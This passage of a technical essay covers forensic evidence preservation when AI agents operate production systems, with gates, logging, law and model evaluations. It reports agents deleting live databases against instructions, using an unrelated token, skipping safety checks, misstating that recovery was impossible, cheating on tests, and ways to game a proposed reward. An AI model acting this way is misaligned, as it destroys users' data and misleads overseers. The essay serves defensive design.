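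Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in his own post, writing that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit had backups and a one-click restore. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes his explanation for the false claim about recovery, which was that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

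The two sides therefore agree that the agent deleted the data and that recovery was possible, but they differ on why the agent got recovery wrong. SaaStr describes deception and an attempt at concealment, while Masad's explanation requires only that the agent didn't know recovery was possible. A harness log could have helped settle this. If it showed that the agent had tried a rollback, seen it succeed and then called it impossible, SaaStr's description would be hard to dispute. A log with no rollback attempt and no search of the documentation would mean that the agent had stated a guess as a fact.

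Much of the public evidence about the agent's behaviour consists of screenshots of its answers, including one that gave panic at empty query results as the reason. These answers are weak evidence of what happened inside the model. When a model is asked why it did something, it generates a new answer based on the conversation so far, and that answer may have little to do with what caused the action.

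Lemkin could have checked the claim about recovery. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent instead of relying on it. A false report that data is gone can also cause data loss, because someone who believes it may let the last backup expire or build a new database over the old one. A person should try to restore the data to a separate machine before anyone gives up on it.

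The incident also shows why the target field must be precise. SaaStr's team hadn't realised that the development version of the application used the same database as the live one. An entry that gave the target only as "database" would have hidden the problem, but someone can look up a server's exact name. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that its agent could now read the company's documentation and that a new database view made it easier to tell development from production. The agent should now be right about rollbacks more often, and training may make its reports more honest, but somebody still has to check each report.

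The harness log is also incomplete, because one tool call can run a script that performs fifty operations, and the harness records only the script and its output. To find out what the script did, an engineer has to compare the log with the records that Kubernetes, the database and the cloud provider keep.

### What stated reasoning adds

A list of commands doesn't show why the agent chose them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore require an agent to log the signals it used, the hypotheses it considered, its reasons for choosing an action and its confidence. Google's control systems, which carry out the actions, keep separate traces of what they did, so an engineer can compare them with the agent's log.

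The hypothesis for entry 2 in the checkout log shows the next engineer that the agent suspected a cache. If no entry mentions settings, the engineer also knows that nobody has checked whether replica 7 was running with an old value. The harness should require the hypothesis before it runs the command, because an agent that writes one afterwards can fit it to the result.

Sometimes the reasoning is the only part of the record that explains an action. Microsoft's agent once shut down a virtual machine after completing three of five required safety checks. The logging service had become unavailable, and the agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which a shutdown had been safe. A list of its commands would show the three checks and the shutdown but not the remembered case. The harness should log any memories it gives the model for the same reason it logs tool results.

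Written reasoning is still an incomplete record. A model can leave out the reason for a decision, or write a sensible justification for a choice it made for other reasons. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, so the harness may never receive the original. An engineer can use the reasoning to decide where to look, but shouldn't treat it as proof. If the agent writes that it compared all twelve replicas, the log should contain that query. SANS similarly required each finding in its 2026 contest to point to a specific artifact, such as a file or log entry. Reasoning that looks harmless is even weaker evidence that the agent's actual reasons were harmless.

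### Costs of keeping the record

The text of the log takes little space if the harness stores each addition to the conversation only once. If an agent makes 200 calls and each adds 20 kB to its conversation with the model, the log takes 4 MB. A harness usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so logging every request in full would take about 400 MB. Two heap dumps of replica 7 take 17 GB, so the captures add far more to the storage bill than the log does.

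Sensitive data is a bigger problem than storage space, because a log that nobody can edit keeps any passwords or addresses in the results. Brezinski and Killalea point out that even plain access logs can reveal how individual people behave.

The shop can avoid most of this by keeping the contents out of the chain. Each entry holds only a digest of the full result, and the result goes to a separate store with tighter access and an earlier deletion date. The chain can still be verified after the shop deletes the result, because it covers only the digest. The log still shows that the agent ran the query and when, but nobody can verify anymore what came back. Commands need the same treatment if they contain personal data, such as a search for one customer's email address.

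However, a digest can reveal a short value. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all within minutes to find the one that matches. The harness can prevent this by adding a long random number to each result before hashing it. It stores that number with the result and deletes both together.

If a filter removes a password before the harness stores a result, the entry should record the removal and the filter's version. Otherwise a later reader may think the system itself returned a blank.

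How long to keep each record depends on how much later someone might need to ask about it. For the checkout, the thirty-day limit on dumps could also apply to full results, and the shop could keep the entries for a year, long enough to compare this December's rush with the last one. European data-protection law generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so keeping a heap dump of customer data just in case it proves useful isn't lawful.

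### When the law requires preservation

An ordinary outage rarely creates a legal duty to keep a heap dump, but a threatened lawsuit can. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved electronic information for litigation but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore the information or obtain it elsewhere. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". Taft's *The Purpose of Proposed Rule 37(e)* treats this limit as the centre of the reform.

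Courts can impose the harshest measures, such as telling a jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable, only if they find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. Before the rule took effect in December 2015, several federal appeals courts had accepted negligence as enough, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The committee behind the change thought the conflicting standards had led companies to spend too much on preservation, as it explained in a note reproduced by e-Discovery Team.

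The duty to preserve evidence begins when a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A few minutes of failed orders wouldn't normally meet that test. But suppose the leaking replica also charged some customers twice, and a lawyer's letter arrives a week later. The shop then has to stop deleting relevant records, which lawyers call a legal hold. The hold applies to the thirty-day limit on the heap dump and to any cleanup job the agent can run. Somebody has to set it in the harness and the evidence store, because the letter won't reach the agent automatically.

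Rule 37(e) would probably not apply to the lost memory if the agent restarted replica 7 before anyone could foresee a claim. But if the agent deletes the logs after the letter because nobody set the hold, a court could well find that the shop failed to take reasonable steps. Any argument about intent would probably depend on what the shop's staff knew and did.

The European Union's AI Act contains a rule much closer to the forensic one. The provider of a high-risk AI system must investigate after a serious incident. Article 73(6), as published on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, prohibits "any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes, until the provider has informed the authorities. The paragraph doesn't require the provider to wait for their permission.

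Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Freshfields gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 after a death, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postpones the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. It doesn't postpone Article 73, which is in another chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 73 depends on the postponed classification, so the most likely reading is that the duty will take practical effect when the classification does. That happens on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and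 critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by those dates mostly come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

Even then, Article 73(6) wouldn't apply to replica 7. The checkout isn't an AI system, and an agent that debugs an online shop is very unlikely to count as high-risk. Under the amendment, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as service efficiency or automation isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

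The rule could apply if the failing live system were high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants and has begun rejecting people unlawfully. Rolling back the ranking model to test a theory would alter the system under investigation, so the provider should preserve the failing version and inform the authorities before its debugging agent does this. The text is less clear about a rollback meant only to stop the harm, since the same paragraph also requires corrective action without delay. Preserving the failing version first would be prudent there too.

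The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to keep any data and documents the office needs to assess compliance. This power mainly covers AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, whether or not they are high-risk, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure. It could cover the logs of a debugging agent sold by the company that trained its model. It would not cover a company that only uses the agent, unless that company belonged to the same corporate group as the provider.

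## Allowing changes only after evidence is safe

In the invented checkout log, an engineer deleted replica 7's pod before anyone had exported its local logs, and only a check before the deletion could have saved them. A gate is a check outside the model that an action must pass before it runs. A gate that protects evidence lets a write run only if a capture of the target meets four conditions:

- The capture exists.
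- It is recent.
- It has passed a restore test, meaning that a person or program has opened or loaded the copy and found what should be there.
- The credential that makes the change can't alter or delete it.

For the checkout, the gate could work like this:

1. The agent requests a write and names the action and the exact target. It holds no credential that could carry out the write.
2. The gate looks up what the action destroys in a fixed list. For a restart, the list includes the process's memory. If the action isn't on the list, the gate refuses it.
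3. The gate searches the evidence store for a capture of each item and checks its target, its age and the result of its restore test.
4. It checks that the credential for the change has no rights to alter or delete those captures.
5. If all the conditions hold, the gate runs the action once and logs it. Otherwise it tells the agent which condition failed.

A check that returns no result counts as a failure. The gate also reads these facts directly from the evidence store, because an agent can report a copy that it never made.

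Captures need an exemption from the gate because they are also writes, and requiring a capture before every write would make the first capture impossible. The capture service already limits how many captures the agent can request.

The evidence an agent must capture before an action depends on what the action destroys. Before the agent takes replica 7 out of the load balancer, the gate requires only a connection list and some thread dumps, which take seconds to capture. A restart also erases the heap, so the gate requires a heap dump too.

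### A restart and a deletion

Suppose the shop lets its agent request restarts and deletions through this gate. On the night of the leak, the order database's disk is also 95% full, and the agent proposes deleting a 200 GB table of abandoned baskets.

| Condition | Restarting replica 7 | Deleting the table |
|---|---|---|
| Capture exists | Connection list, thread dumps, heap dump, local logs | Full export of the table and its structure |
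| Capture is recent | Same process start time, and less than ten minutes old | No row has changed since the export began |
| Restore test passed | The analysis tool reads the dump to the end, and its size fits the memory in use | A separate database loads the export, and the rows match |
| Out of reach | Evidence store in another account | Evidence store in another account |
| Time needed | About three minutes | More than an hour |

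The two actions need different rules for how recent the evidence must be. Replica 7's memory changes constantly, so every heap dump is slightly out of date, but one from five minutes ago still shows what is leaking. An export of the table, however, has to be complete. If the checkout adds 300 baskets a minute and the export is 40 minutes old, the deletion loses 12,000 baskets. The operator should therefore switch the checkout to a new table before the export starts.

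For the restart, the gate adds little time to the three-minute plan. The dump should reach the evidence store a little after 2:30, and reading it through at 500 MB/s takes another 17 seconds. Reading the whole file catches truncation or damage, but it can't show whether the dump explains the leak.

The deletion takes much longer, because exporting 200 GB at 100 MB/s takes 33 minutes and loading it elsewhere probably takes at least as long. The disk might fill up first, but most cloud platforms can enlarge it while the database is running, after which the deletion is no longer urgent. Renaming the table and waiting a day before deleting it is also sensible. If a forgotten program still uses the table, it will fail, and an engineer can restore the old name in a second.

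The target can also change between the check and the action. If the platform replaces replica 7 just after the gate approves a restart, the restart would hit a healthy new process. The gate should compare the start time again as it sends the command, and hold back other writes to the same target until the command finishes.

### Designs in use or proposed

No published design described here has all four conditions, but several have parts of such a gate.

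Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent comes closest to a simple gate. It can read freely, but by default it waits for approval before writing. According to Microsoft's documentation, it blocks delete and remove commands and returns an error that sends the user to Azure's web portal. Teams can also choose an autonomous mode, which Microsoft recommends for non-production systems and trusted recurring tasks.

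This policy protects stored data better than it protects volatile state. A restart counts as a write, so one click can approve it even if nobody has copied the memory. An easy improvement would be to add a line to the approval request that shows whether the memory has been copied.

Microsoft is building a scoring system that would rate restarting a machine as less risky than deallocating it, which means stopping it and giving up its hardware. Acting on a disposable test machine would score as less risky than acting on one that production depends on. Proof that a machine has stopped responding would count in favour of acting, and a missing check would count against it. Microsoft uses the word "evidence" for the grounds for an action. Those grounds can be excellent for restarting replica 7 even though its memory hasn't been copied, so a gate has to check both that the restart is justified and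 that the memory has been saved.

Google puts a separate control program between its agents and its production systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every tool built for agents to support a dry run, which predicts the effects of a change without making it. Before a real change, the control program does a dry run, confirms that the target has an open incident and checks for other actions in progress. Rate limits and automatic cut-offs stop an agent that repeats itself. If the risk looks unusually high, the program sends the request to a person, even if the agent could normally act alone. Engineers can also pause every agent action at once with a "Red Button".

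A dry run would show that a restart replaces replica 7's pod, but it wouldn't show what is in the pod's memory. Google's list of checks doesn't include one for captures, though one would fit naturally there. The control program applies the same capacity check to people and agents before it drains traffic. A capture check should also cover both, since an engineer deleted replica 7's logs.

*CEPHMAESTRO* (Esaulov and Wan, 2026) describes an agent for Ceph, a system that spreads stored data over many machines. The model can only choose from 112 typed tools, and a fixed safety layer determines what happens to each request. The layer looks up the action's risk in a four-level table. Reading the cluster's status is low risk, restarting a service is high, and deleting data is critical. Some settings raise the level, such as reducing the number of copies of the data to one. An action missing from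 the table counts as high risk. High and critical actions need confirmation, a session can include at most 20 managed actions, and the layer logs every attempt.

The safety layer classified all 95 labelled test actions correctly. In a separate test with requests in ordinary language, it stopped all 37 high-risk cases for confirmation. The published scores imply that it also stopped roughly 8 to 21 of the other 85 requests unnecessarily, depending on which of five models chose the tools.

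The perfect classification score mainly shows that the software applies its table correctly, and can't establish whether the table is right for another company's systems. Esaulov and Wan tested a prototype on a three-machine cluster and left planted instructions and role-specific permissions to future work. Their layer prompts for confirmation before a deletion but doesn't check whether a copy exists.

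### Undo, and what it can't bring back

An undo mechanism lets an agent try a repair and reverse it if it makes things worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a research agent around this idea. It treats each repair as a transaction, a group of up to 20 commands that it either keeps or reverses as a whole. The agent records the starting state, runs the commands and then compares the system's severity before and after. Severity is a weighted sum:

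μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service promises (such as a response-time limit), and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. A complete outage has infinite severity.

If severity has not risen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, a separate undo program reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 after the agent installs a faulty software version, so the undo program brings it back to 15. In another, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent empties a machine, then falls to 9, and the agent keeps the change.

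A repair that the agent keeps leaves severity no higher than before, and reversing a repair restores the earlier state, so no completed repair can leave severity above its starting level. This guarantee requires an exact undo and only one agent making changes at a time. Chen and colleagues therefore reject actions that have no undo, or replace them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. They acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult in practice, particularly for a program's internal state and its effects on outside systems.

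Using the 2024 model GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 faults in the AIOpsLab benchmark when it could undo failed attempts and try again. The next best agent repaired 6. With only one attempt per fault, STRATUS repaired 2, and when it could retry but not undo, it repaired 3. The sample is small, but the difference between 3 and 9 suggests that failed repairs left the system harder to fix.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 faults, with or without undo. In eight of the problems, restarting the failing pods was enough, because the benchmark's fault injector didn't recognise the new pods. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting pods may not work on real faults that persist.

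This kind of undo has a serious gap because it can't restore destroyed evidence. STRATUS can treat deleting a pod as reversible because it has saved Kubernetes' description of the pod and can create another from it, but the new pod has none of the old one's memory. Restarting replica 7 would also clear the alert and lower severity, so the agent would count it as a success and keep the change. The example in which STRATUS empties a machine has the same problem, since evicting pods destroys their memory and local logs.

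A capture gate would add the missing check that evidence is safe before the agent makes a change. It would also limit retries, because every further restart would need a new capture. STRATUS allows nine retries per fault, but if the capture service allows only two heap dumps per incident, the gate would block a third restart and the agent would have to call a person.

None of these results shows how often a gate prevents harm in production. Microsoft and Google give no error rates for their gates, and the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Esaulov and Wan used test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, found that production evidence for other operations agents is also limited. Every production report it covered came from the company that built the agent, and nobody had independently replicated the results.

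### The Azure virtual machine

The logging service failed, and Microsoft's agent deallocated a virtual machine after only three of five safety checks. The existing approval policy didn't stop the agent because it didn't cover the path the action took.

A gate that required five recorded results would have refused the request, because it would have found only three. The similar case the agent remembered is not a result for this machine. But this works only if the agent's own account has no permission to deallocate machines, so every such request has to go through the gate.

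The failed logging service was also a reason to take more care with evidence. Deallocating a machine clears its memory and temporary disk. If the machine's last log lines never reached the logging service, the only copy may have been on that machine. The capture condition would have delayed the shutdown until somebody saved those lines, even if all five checks had passed.

However, the gate doesn't check whether shutting down the machine is a good idea. If the five checks pass and the capture is complete, it would allow a shutdown that interrupts service to customers for no reason. Investigators could find out what had happened only after the interruption.

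### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database. Statements from the founder and the hosting provider confirm that date and show that the loss was not permanent, although some accounts give the date as 25 April and describe the loss as permanent.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that two credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. The deletion took one request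 and, by Crane's account, nine seconds.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so Crane believed they were gone too. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, whether or not customers had set up their own. The deletion made the backups look unavailable on the website, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway has recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back.

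Crane wrote the first post more than 30 hours after the deletion, while Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a later post by Crane, dated 27 April, confirming that Railway recovered the data. Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says they couldn't, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the setup page didn't make the choice clear.

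The backups that PocketOS knew about would have failed the gate's conditions. The token that deleted the volume could also delete the backups stored in it, and the other backup was three months old. The token couldn't reach Railway's disaster backup, but PocketOS had no restore test for that backup and apparently didn't know it existed. The gate would therefore have blocked the deletion. That would have been the right decision even though the data later proved recoverable, because nobody at PocketOS could have known that on the Friday.

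A gate in Cursor's harness might not have helped, since the agent sent its request directly to Railway with a token it had found. Crane argues that the provider's interface has to enforce such limits, because a model may not follow its instructions. The customer also has to keep tokens with delete permission off any machine where an agent works.

Another Railway customer had lost a volume through the programming interface on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that such deletions were permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the window had been extended to the programming interface. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

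That change would probably have spared PocketOS most of the damage, but a 48-hour window is short. If nobody had noticed the deletion on Friday afternoon, the window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before the office reopened.

A recovery window also needs a restore test. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), another thread on the forum, a customer describes trying to recover a database volume that they had deleted by accident and that held only development data. Railway's tool listed the volume as attached and "Ready", but the customer couldn't read the files, and the volume still had a deletion date. A gate that checked only the status would have accepted that volume as a good copy.

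### Which rules tools can enforce

| Rule | How far tools can enforce it | What a tool can check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes no stored data | Fully | Whether the agent's account has permission to delete | Volatile state, which a restart also destroys |
| The harness logs every tool call | Fully | Whether an entry exists before the command runs | What a script did after it started |
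| The credential for a change can't touch the capture | Fully | Permissions on the evidence store | Mistakes by the store's own administrators |
| A capture exists before a write | Partly | Whether the store has a file for this exact target | Whether the file contains the cause |
| The evidence is recent | Partly | Timestamps and the process's start time | How old is too old for this fault |
| The capture can be restored | Partly | Whether the copy loads and the counts match | Whether it will answer later questions |
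| The agent saves the state that matters | Depends on judgment | Whether it followed a standard list for the service | Which state matters in an unfamiliar fault |
| The change is justified | Depends on judgment | Whether an incident is open and every required check passed | Whether the diagnosis is right |

"Fully" is accurate only if the agent has no other credentials and no other route to the system. Railway now has a simple rule of this kind, which blocks AI agents from running its command for deleting files from a volume. The block works only if the command can detect that an agent is calling it. Withholding the delete permission from the agent's account is more reliable.

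Someone has to choose a number or a list in advance for the partly enforceable rules, and the gate then applies it. Ten minutes is a reasonable age limit for a heap dump of a slow leak, but far too long for a fault that comes and goes in seconds.

A gate can also approve a write when the agent has saved the wrong state. If replica 7 is leaking because the payment service never closes its connections, the most useful evidence is in the payment service, but the gate would allow the restart because the heap dump of replica 7 is complete. The shop can reduce this risk by adding to the standard list whenever an investigation fails for lack of evidence. For new kinds of fault, the shop has to rely on what the model has learned about which state to save.

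### Approval fatigue and delay

Many engineers object to gates because approvals wear people out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue: people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless.

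Hyrax reports Anthropic's figures from a more worrying test, in which human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%) and didn't get worse over time. Anthropic sells the product that uses this classifier, and the rates may not apply to on-call engineers, because approving a coding agent's commands differs from handling an outage at night. But if on-call engineers caught 13.6% of wrong fixes instead of the half assumed earlier, waiting for their approval in the replica 7 example would be worthwhile for up to about six and a half minutes instead of 24.

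These figures are a good argument against asking a person about every write, but a much weaker one against a capture gate, because a program checks the gate's conditions and doesn't get tired. If one replica in twelve is failing and there is a fresh, tested capture, the gate can allow a restart without asking a person, and ask only in other cases. Even the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, so permissions and captures are still necessary behind it.

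People also seem to read whole plans more carefully than single commands. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual requests. An on-call engineer could therefore approve one repair plan per incident. Microsoft points out that if people approve only the plan, everything after it runs unchecked, so the gate checks each write as it happens. If the agent changes its plan, it should have to ask for approval again.

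Delay is the more serious objection. For replica 7, the gate adds less than half a minute, and the other eleven replicas keep serving customers. If all twelve fail and the capture stalls, the gate could block the only available repair. The service's owners can prevent this with the capture limit they set in advance, such as 30 seconds for the checkout. When the limit expires, the gate allows the restart with whatever the agent has saved and logs which captures are missing. If the gate breaks down, an engineer also needs to be able to make changes without it, through a personal account with every command logged.

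The time limit should apply only to actions such as restarts, which destroy evidence but leave stored data in place. A deletion should wait until a copy of the data has passed the restore test, however long that takes. If a full disk is blocking orders, the operator can enlarge it or move files elsewhere in the meantime.

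## Training agents to preserve evidence

How well an agent chooses what to save when debugging an unfamiliar fault depends on the model's training and the instructions in its prompt. Instructions take much less work than training, since a team can write them in an afternoon.

### Instructions in the prompt

Anthropic gives its coding agent, Claude Code, written instructions about destructive actions. According to *System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of a passage from version 2.1.32, the model should ask the user before it deletes files, drops database tables, kills processes or does anything else that is hard to reverse. When it meets an obstacle, it should not "use destructive actions as a shortcut to simply make it go away". If it finds unfamiliar files, branches or settings, it should investigate before deleting or overwriting them, because they may be the user's unfinished work. If it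 finds a lock file, which a program creates to show that it is using a resource, it should find out which process holds the lock instead of deleting the file.

The lock-file rule comes closest to a rule for preserving evidence, because the lock is a clue to what went wrong. But the passage mainly protects people's work. It includes no instruction to copy a process's memory before killing the process, and the model can go ahead once the user agrees.

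Anthropic also tells the model that "The cost of pausing to confirm is low". That is usually true while somebody is writing code. On a live system, waiting can cost both evidence and orders. A prompt for a debugging agent should therefore treat captures differently from restarts. For the checkout, it could read:

> Before you end a process, replace a pod or delete a file, ask the capture service to save whatever that action would destroy. Don't wait for approval before capturing. If a capture fails, say so when you request the restart. If the capture time limit runs out, request the restart anyway and list what is missing. If you don't recognise some state, treat it as evidence until you know what it is.

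No instruction guarantees that a model will follow it. Replit's agent deleted the database after Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. The same instruction can also affect some models more than others. In Anthropic's test of cheating, as summarised by the website allthings.how, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each cheated in 45% of cases by default. A prompt against cheating reduced the rate to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7. Cheating is a different fault from destroying evidence, but a team that changes its model should probably retest its preservation instructions.

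People can also cancel an instruction without meaning to. Claude Code's users can tell it to work without asking for confirmation, which is reasonable for a coding tool. But an on-call engineer who types "just get it working" may mean only that the problem is urgent, and a model could take this as permission to skip capturing evidence.

### Two tests of destructive actions

Developers measure this kind of behaviour before they release a model and publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, describes two tests of destructive actions.

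One is a simulation in which the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, with little time and nobody to ask. A second model generates the tool results, so no real system is at risk. A run fails if the model takes a destructive action, such as disrupting other users or services. It also fails if the model is "ineffective", meaning it refuses to start or gives up without looking for a safe alternative.

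Mythos Preview failed in 0.8% of its runs, taking destructive actions in 0.3% and giving up too soon in 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, lists the totals from Anthropic's chart for two earlier models, 25.0% for Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. These totals also combine both kinds of failure, so the 25.0% for Opus 4.5 is not its rate of destructive actions alone.

For the other test, Anthropic searched its internal Claude Code sessions for moments when a model had deleted files, killed jobs or forcibly overwritten a project's version history without explicit permission. It cut each session off just before the destructive action, had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each choose the next action, and used another model to judge the choice. According to the same notes, Mythos Preview chose a destructive action in 18% to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%, depending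 on which model's sessions Anthropic replayed.

For Mythos Preview, even the lower replay figure is sixty times the 0.3% from the simulation. Most of the gap probably comes from how Anthropic chose the sessions, since every replay starts at a point where a model did something destructive. If one session in 200 reaches such a point, and the model then acts destructively 20% of the time, only one session in 1,000 contains a destructive action. The earlier part of the session may also matter, because models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. Anthropic warns that the size of the difference between the two models depends heavily on where the sessions come from.

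Neither percentage estimates how often a model destroys things in ordinary use. The replay is more useful for comparing models at dangerous moments, and the simulation has the advantage of also counting excessive caution as a failure.

Anthropic's broader automated audit, in which one model investigates another's behaviour across many scenarios, also checked whether models admitted to destructive actions. It found no case in which the final Mythos Preview failed to disclose one fully. This is encouraging for the rule about documenting each step, but the harness still needs its own log.

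### Later Claude models

Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Mythos 5, its next Mythos model, did about as well as Opus 4.8 in behaviour tests but slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says it still sometimes acted destructively. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. This matters if an engineer relies on the agent's account of what it captured.

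Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) describes the model as "much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions". Anthropic had also widened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. In November it released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Mowshowitz's review of their system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that the card includes sections on impossible tasks and sandbox escapes.

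Impossible tasks are particularly relevant to debugging because an agent is most likely to take a destructive shortcut when no permitted fix works. But a description such as "much less likely" can't be compared numerically with 25.0%, 8.2% and 0.8%, and a wider set of tests measures something different anyway.

### How OpenAI trained its coding models

OpenAI at first relied mainly on containment. The first system card for Codex, its coding agent, listed accidental data destruction among the mistakes Codex could make outside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. By November 2025, the contents list of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card included a section on avoiding data-destructive actions.

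OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company trained a coding model to leave users' edits intact. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made during the task. It addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a higher reward. While the coding model worked, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits. The coding model earned a reward if it didn't undo them.

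OpenAI also added instructions to Codex so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits. It built a test to check whether the model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The card gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples of simple requests that can lead to dangerous commands.

OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Those tests cover unauthorised transactions and excessive access as well as data loss, so the overall result doesn't show how much data loss fell.

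### What these tests leave out

An agent could do well on all of these tests and still restart replica 7 without copying its memory. The tests mostly concern things that somebody would miss, such as files, code changes and running jobs. After the restart, customers can order again and the engineer is pleased, so nobody misses the memory until the leak returns.

Another difference is that Anthropic's replay test looks for destructive actions that nobody explicitly allowed, but a restart erases the contents of memory even if an engineer approves it.

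A test of destructive actions could even penalise an agent for preserving evidence. A heap dump pauses replica 7 and may lose a few orders, so a judge looking for disruption to other users could fail the agent that took the dump and pass one that restarted the replica without it. Scoring evidence preservation correctly requires knowing what state existed before each action, what the action destroyed and whether a safe copy already existed.

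### A possible reward for the checkout

A trainer could reward preservation directly. The formula below is a proposal with invented weights. It assumes the model practises on copies of the checkout with planted faults, so the trainer knows the cause and which evidence would reveal it.

R = 12D + 12E − 0.005L − 2W

- D is the diagnosis. It is 1 if the agent names the right cause, 0 if it reports the cause as unknown and −1 if it names a wrong one.
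- E is the share of the useful evidence that the agent saves, from 0 to 1. For replica 7, the heap dump counts for 0.6, the local logs for 0.2, and the connection list and thread dumps together for 0.2. A capture counts only if it passes a restore test.
- L is the number of orders lost, which measures delay.
- W is the number of unneeded writes, meaning changes that neither capture evidence nor help to restore service.

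One point stands for $1,000 in the earlier examples. The 12 for evidence matches the estimated $12,000 value of a memory dump, and the 0.005 matches a $5 order. The diagnosis has the same weight as the evidence, so a lucky guess can't be worth more than the evidence needed to check it.

| What the agent does | D | E | L | W | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts after one minute, saves nothing, reports the cause as unknown | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | −0.1 |
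| Restarts after one minute, saves nothing, names the right cause | 1 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 11.9 |
| Follows the three-minute plan, reports the cause as unknown | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Follows the three-minute plan, names the right cause | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 24.0 |
| Follows the plan, names the right cause, but also changes two unrelated settings | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 20.0 |

No agent in this table deletes stored data, so a test that counted only deletions would score all five runs the same.

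Counting lost orders instead of minutes lets one formula cover both small and large faults. While replica 7 stays in traffic, each minute of delay means 25 lost orders, a penalty of about 0.1 points. If the whole checkout is down, each minute means 600 lost orders, a penalty of 3 points, so the agent should learn to take a quick capture and restart.

### How an agent could game the reward

The easiest way to game this reward is to capture everything. Suppose an agent takes a heap dump of all twelve replicas while they are serving customers. About 160 orders fail during the pauses, which lowers the reward by 0.8 points, but the one dump that matters adds 7.2 points. An agent that isn't sure which replica is faulty can therefore score higher by dumping them all. This also creates 103 GB of files full of customers' details, which the formula doesn't penalize.

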